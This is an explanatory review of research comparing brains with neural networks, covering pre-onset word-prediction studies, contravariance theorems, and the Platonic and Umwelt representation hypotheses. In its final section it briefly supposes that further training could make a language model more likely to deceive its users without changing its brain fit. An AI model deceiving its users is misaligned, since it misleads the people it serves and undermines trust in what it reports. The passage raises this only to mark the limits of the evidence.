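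### Whether the brain predicts words before hearing them

If the brain, like a language model, predicts the next word, its activity should show signs of the prediction before the word is heard. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for these signs in nine epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers also asked 50 other people to guess each of the podcast's 5,113 words from the preceding ones. These people were right 28 percent of the time on average, and the words they guessed easily were mostly ones that GPT-2 also predicted well.

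Goldstein and colleagues used each word's vector to predict the patients' brain activity at various times before and after the word began. The predictions were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before its onset. When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, activity before the onset matched that guess, and activity afterward matched the word the patients heard. The researchers concluded that the brain continuously predicts upcoming words.

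The regression could produce the same result even if the brain predicted nothing. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock," so the vector for "Holmes" can be used to estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock" half a second earlier. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They first reproduced the effect in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. As in the 2022 study, brain activity before a word was easier to predict when the word was predictable.

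They then replaced the brain recordings with either the fixed vectors of the words in the story or the sound of the speech, neither of which can predict anything. Both effects appeared again, including with the podcast from the 2022 study. Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation, for example by removing word pairs that occurred more than once. The early effect in the sound recordings remained after that step, and also after subtracting from each vector whatever could be predicted from the previous word's vector. The regression can still learn which sounds tend to come before a word as long as the vector identifies that word.

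The same problem seems to affect the result with GPT-2's wrong guesses. GPT-2 derives each guess from the preceding words, so the guess carries information about what the patients have just heard, and the match could reflect the brain's response to those earlier words. Schönmann and colleagues argue that this method cannot show that the brain predicts language unless the brain signal is easier to predict than the stimulus alone would allow, which was not the case in their data. They do not deny that the brain predicts language, and they cite many studies in which responses to a word depend on how predictable it was.

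Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, reanalyzed the same Sherlock Holmes recordings and the podcast recordings. They removed from each word's vector what it shared with the eight words before it, and the early effect remained. They took this to mean that correlations between words were not the cause, but Schönmann and colleagues' results suggest that correcting the vectors is not enough to rule out those correlations.

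Azizpour and colleagues' other test avoids this problem. If the brain activates a word in advance, activity before the word should resemble activity after it. They fitted a regression to activity about 300 milliseconds after each word began, when the response was strongest, and used it to predict earlier activity. It succeeded only for activity in the last 400 milliseconds or so before the word, at most. Adding the next word's vector to the model also improved its predictions only once people had heard that word. eLife's editors rated the evidence incomplete, partly because the brain might represent an expected word differently from one it has heard, in which case this test would not detect the prediction.

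### Changing the sentences or the model

Antonello (2026) points out in a commentary on the dispute, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, that all such analyses are correlational, and calls for experiments that test causes. Two recent studies intervene, one by changing what people read and the other by changing the models.

In 2024, Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used a model based on GPT2-XL to choose new sentences that should activate the language network either strongly or barely. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose data had not been used to fit the model. This experiment resembles the one that used a network to design images to drive V4 neurons. The result shows that the model's predictions hold even for sentences chosen to produce extreme responses, but not that the brain and GPT-2 process sentences similarly.

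In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while remaining good at language modeling, and compared them with closely matched models that fit the brain well. The models that fit the brain poorly did substantially worse on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning. They conclude that brain alignment is critical for robust linguistic competence.

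The result suggests that the features that predict brain activity are also useful for language, though they need not be specific to the brain. For example, word meanings help predict brain activity, so training a model to predict the brain badly might damage its representation of word meanings and so hurt its performance on many tests. The experiment also counts against a simple version of the 2021 conclusion. If a model can stay good at language modeling while losing much of its fit to the brain, learning to predict words does not by itself guarantee a brain-like representation.

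## Whether a shared task explains the match

### Contravariance

Contravariance is the thesis that the harder a task is, the fewer and more alike its solutions are. A program can tell a black picture from a white one by checking any single pixel, so two programs that do this may have nothing else in common. But nearly all simple methods fail at recognizing a chair from any angle in any room. Cao and Yamins (2021) used the thesis in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* to explain why networks built without brain data come to resemble brains. They argued informally, without measuring difficulty or the number of solutions. Yamins and Nayebi have since defined these ideas precisely enough to prove a version of the thesis.

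Their proofs compare two networks, A and B, layer by layer. Two layers have weak alignment if an affine map (weighted sums plus constants) turns A's activations into B's:

*z*ᴮ = *T* *z*ᴬ + *a*

Here *z*ᴬ and *z*ᴮ are the lists of activations, *T* holds the weights and *a* holds the constants. Brain comparisons use the same kind of map, but the fit is never exact. Strong alignment is stricter because it requires each unit in A to have its own counterpart in B, with the same activity up to rescaling. Suppose A has one unit that tracks *x* and another that tracks *y*, while B's units track *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. An affine map converts one pair into the other, but no unit in B matches any unit in A.

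The first theorem, called weak–strong equivalence, shows when this kind of mismatch is impossible. Between layers, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of A therefore has a kink where *x* or *y* crosses zero, while the output of B has one where *x* + *y* or *x* − *y* does. An affine map can stretch and combine outputs but cannot move a kink. If the two networks match linearly both before and after ReLU, their kinks must coincide, so their units must match one to one.

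This holds only for units that the task uses, meaning that their kinks affect the next layer. Let *m* be the smallest number of such units with which the layer can solve the task to a given accuracy, and *d* the total number of units in A's layer. Then:

share of matched units ≥ *m* / *d*

If the task requires 800 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 80 percent of the units must have a match in the other network. If it requires only 50, the guaranteed share falls to 5 percent. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by *m*, the number of units it requires, so a harder task guarantees a closer match. They also prove an approximate version, in which the guarantee weakens as the linear mismatch grows.

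A second result explains why networks might match. When researchers train similar networks from different random weights, the networks match well just before each ReLU step, less well after it, and well again at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. They prove that if the last layers of two networks match linearly, the units one layer earlier must match individually, and the same argument then applies to the layer before that. Roughly, an early disagreement would grow at each later step until the outputs differed. The proof assumes minimal networks, which have no redundant units in any layer. There are exceptions, but they occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

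The approximate version of this theorem can weaken quickly. Each step back multiplies the squared mismatch by *L*², where *L* limits how much the error can grow at that layer. If *L* were 2 at every layer, five steps would multiply the squared mismatch by 1,024. The last layers would then have to match very closely for the theorem to guarantee much about the early ones. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated such constants for real architectures.

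### Whether brains meet the conditions

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable" if certain assumptions about minimality and learning hold. Nobody has verified those assumptions in brains.

The equivalence theorem assumes a close linear match in two adjacent layers, which is much of what the brain studies are meant to establish. The best networks leave about half of the explainable variance in IT unexplained. Networks that predict a region well also often fail to reproduce its relations to other regions. Höfling and colleagues therefore argue that ordinary scores may be enough to identify a useful predictive tool, but that a claim about shared computation needs stronger evidence. In some top networks on Brain-Score, the layer matched to V2 even comes after the layer matched to V4. Yamins and Nayebi consider this ordering weak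 evidence against a matching hierarchy, because the benchmark's V1 and V2 layers are chosen using a small set of texture images.

Zippering needs a match only at the last layer. Two networks trained on the same labels may nearly match there, but a monkey's brain has no layer that outputs those labels. The nearest substitute is behavior, and Gokce and Schrimpf's curves show that even heavily trained networks make noticeably different errors from primates.

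As for minimality, Yamins and Nayebi point out that larger networks keep improving, which suggests that the extra units are useful, but not that they are necessary. Measuring *m* would require something like narrowing a layer and retraining the network until it fails. Yamins and Nayebi also speculate that evolution favored minimal solutions in brains because these save energy. That is plausible, but a brain also benefits from spare neurons, since it has to keep working when neurons are noisy or die.

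The main theorems are also limited to networks with simple feedforward layers, whereas neurons fire spikes and cortex has many feedback loops. Yamins and Nayebi expect the ideas to carry over to many other architectures. They acknowledge that training could lead networks to the rare exceptions, though they see no reason it would.

Some direct evidence supports contravariance as a tendency. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the internal dynamics of recurrent networks more alike, while their weights became more different. They also cite Khosla and colleagues, who found that individual units in networks and brains can have similar tuning, which a linear match alone does not require.

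Among the most accurate vision networks, fit to IT levels off or falls as accuracy rises. This is harder to explain by a shared task, because a stricter demand on performance should leave fewer solutions and so produce a closer match. A defender could reply that the brain did not evolve to eliminate the last errors on ImageNet. This may be right, but defenders would then need to specify in advance which task the brain and the network share. Otherwise, they could attribute any poor match to a difference in task.

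The theory also implies that, among high-performing networks, linear-mapping scores should track behavior better than dissimilarity matrices do, because duplicating some units changes a dissimilarity matrix without changing what the network can do. Bo and colleagues found that dissimilarity matrices tracked behavior better, which Yamins and Nayebi attribute to the many poorly performing, random-weight networks in that study. Repeating the analysis with only high-performing networks would test their explanation.

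### Universality

Contravariance concerns systems that solve the same task, so it does not explain why a network trained on pictures would resemble one trained on text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Pictures and sentences come from the same world, so a system that models either well enough ends up modeling that world. The hypothesis is a form of universality, the thesis that all sufficiently capable systems converge on the same representations.

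Huh and colleagues derive this convergence mathematically for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity these networks assign to two observations approaches, up to a constant:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

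*P* stands for probability. If dogs and leashes each appear in 10 percent of scenes and appear together in 4 percent, the ratio is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4, so they appear together four times as often as they would by chance. In the idealized world, this ratio is the same for pictures and descriptions, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and found that more detailed captions brought language and vision models closer together.

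Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by giving images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. They found each image's nearest neighbors in the vision model and checked how many were also neighbors in the language model, based on the captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01 for 1,024 images, so the agreement is real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

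Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence came from network size. When a layer has many units relative to the number of test items, even unrelated activations can look similar. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair scores higher by chance. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing between images and captions and measured how much similarity remained.

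Gröger and colleagues then checked how closely each similarity score tracked the ability of the language models. For centered kernel alignment, which compares the similarities among all items at once, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the shared-neighbor score, it stayed near 0.85. As models improve, they agree more on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart the items are. They say this refines the hypothesis rather than refuting it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arguing that the hypothesis claims agreement of the strictest kind, while its evidence comes from neighbor overlap, one of the loosest criteria.

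Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly, as additional support. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) spells out the implication that if brains share the representation on which models are converging, whatever pushes models toward it should also make them more brain-like. Brain recordings give this limited support. Training clearly improves the fit, but making a network larger improves the fit to visual cortex only slightly, and the evidence on size is mixed for language.

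### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, explain the same matches without assuming that all systems converge on a common endpoint. An Umwelt is the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot. On this view, the more two systems' data, senses, goals and other constraints overlap, the more similar their representations become. Bosch and colleagues therefore expect partial alignment, with some systems sharing some representations.

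Bosch and colleagues disagree with the universality view mainly about what differences between systems mean. They argue that many differences are systematic and useful, whereas on the universality view, a system that departs from the one best representation has not learned enough. They point to species with different senses, to people whose expertise changes their visual cortex, and to vision networks that rely on texture where people rely on shape. They accept that some representations may be universal, such as one for solid obstacles, but attribute these to overlapping needs.

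The differences between species are weaker evidence against Huh and colleagues' hypothesis than they may seem. Huh and colleagues limit it to systems that perform well on many tasks, and they accept that different senses can supply different information. Studying a bee's brain does not test what happens with vast data and capacity. Bosch and colleagues predict that extra capacity and data would not give a bee human representations, but nobody can run that experiment.

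Their point about which networks researchers have tested is stronger. People took the photographs, named the categories and chose the tasks, so the networks may all represent the world in a human-centered way. Huh and colleagues themselves list researchers' wish to imitate human abilities as a possible cause of convergence.

Mahner and colleagues found that dimensions shared more widely across networks tended to fit macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74, which is relevant to both views. The convergence was far from complete, since no dimension scored above 0.54 on a scale where 1 means perfect recurrence in the other networks. The most widely shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by concept, while human raters could not interpret 78 percent of the least shared ones. Architecture made no significant difference, which fits universality.

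The task did matter, however. Among networks with the same architecture and training images, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on simpler image-processing tasks. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored lower than networks trained on many kinds of objects. Both results would be expected if shared constraints drive alignment. A supporter of universality could answer that narrow training stops a network from converging. Mahner and colleagues note that their set of networks is skewed toward tasks that people find useful.

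The Umwelt view makes it easy to explain a match after finding it, because any two systems have some constraints in common. The view is testable only if researchers can measure how much the constraints overlap before they compare the representations.

### Useful features without a shared objective

Antonello and Huth (2024) argue in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that predicting the next word is one of many ways to discover useful features of language. Language models may therefore fit the brain because both use these features, even if the brain has a different objective.

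Antonello and Huth took 97 representations from language models, translation systems and other language programs, and used each to predict fMRI responses in five people listening to stories. Representations that were better for predicting the next word also predicted the brain responses better, with a correlation of 0.847. Antonello and Huth then measured how general each representation was by testing how well it could help reconstruct the others. Generality correlated about as strongly with how well a representation predicted the brain responses, at 0.864.

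They also scored each representation on how well it predicted the internal activity of an English-to-German translation model. These scores correlated with brain fit at 0.780, although none of the participants spoke fluent German. That correlation doesn't show that their brains were translating into German, so the similar correlation for next-word prediction is poor evidence that the brain's objective is to predict words.

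A comparison of GPT-2's layers supports the same conclusion. The last layer predicts the next word best, but in the small version of the model, the ninth of twelve layers fit the brain responses better. Adding the last layer to the ninth explained no additional variance in those responses.

These results do not establish that generality causes the fit. The three correlations are too similar to tell the explanations apart, and the 97 representations are not independent because they come from only about a dozen programs. Antonello and Huth accept that the brain may well predict upcoming words. A prediction objective could also shape the language system as it develops without producing next-word predictions that fMRI could detect, but Antonello and Huth consider that version of the theory too vague to test.

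Feature discovery is compatible with a broad form of contravariance, because a hard enough language task may force a system to learn general features. But it conflicts with the narrower claim that a good fit shows which task the brain performs.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Bosch and colleagues propose testing networks whose data, architecture and goals are much less like those of humans. Suppose researchers trained a large network to hunt insects using bat echoes, until it did this as well as today's vision networks recognize objects. If universality is right, then as the network improves, its representations of things that both bats and people can detect should become more like those in vision networks and human brains. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, the network should come to resemble a bat's brain more than a human's, and the difference should persist with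 more data and capacity.

To test contravariance, researchers would keep the echoes the same and make the hunting task harder. If contravariance holds, networks with different designs should become more like one another, and more like the bat's brain if the bat solves the same task. For language, the most informative test would compare models whose features are equally general but that differ in how well they predict words. If the models that predict words better still fit the brain better, generality cannot be the whole explanation.

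The closest existing evidence comes from Raugel and colleagues, who found that a network trained on images of human surroundings fit the brain better than otherwise identical networks trained on images of cells or satellite views. The Umwelt hypothesis implies this result, but the other two networks might have fit the brain equally well with more training.

### From brain matches to AI systems

Huh and colleagues draw conclusions about AI from convergence in general, including the brain matches as part of the evidence. They suggest that language models could acquire some grasp of the visual world from text alone, and that larger models may make fewer false statements as they represent reality more accurately, provided the training data are complete and diverse enough. The second suggestion also assumes that training doesn't reward falsehoods, because a system with an accurate model of the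 world can still produce them. Yamins and Nayebi cite an earlier theorem by Nayebi that if two minimal systems perform almost optimally on the same tasks, their internal states must correspond one to one.

Some AI safety researchers are interested in a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that most capable minds would divide the world into similar concepts. If AI systems have concepts like ours, it might be easier to interpret the systems and to specify what they should do. Matches between networks and brains are some evidence for the hypothesis, at least for the objects and word meanings that the experiments cover.

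These matches are not evidence about goals or values. The regression shows that a network contains information that helps predict a brain area's responses, but not how either system uses that information, and two systems may use the same information for different goals. In most of these experiments, monkeys looked at pictures and people read or listened, without having to choose anything. The recordings also come mainly from visual cortex and the language network, not from the brain systems that weigh rewards and choose actions.

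A model's behavior can also change while most of its representations stay nearly the same. Yamins and Nayebi cite studies in which training language models further on a new task mainly affected the top layers. A model could therefore keep nearly the same fit to the language network while becoming more or less likely to deceive its users.

The theorems do not close this gap, because they apply to systems that already solve the same task, and predicting text or following instructions is not the task that shaped human motives. Even a guaranteed 80 percent match in a layer of 1,000 units could leave 200 units without a counterpart, and a difference in goals could depend on those units.
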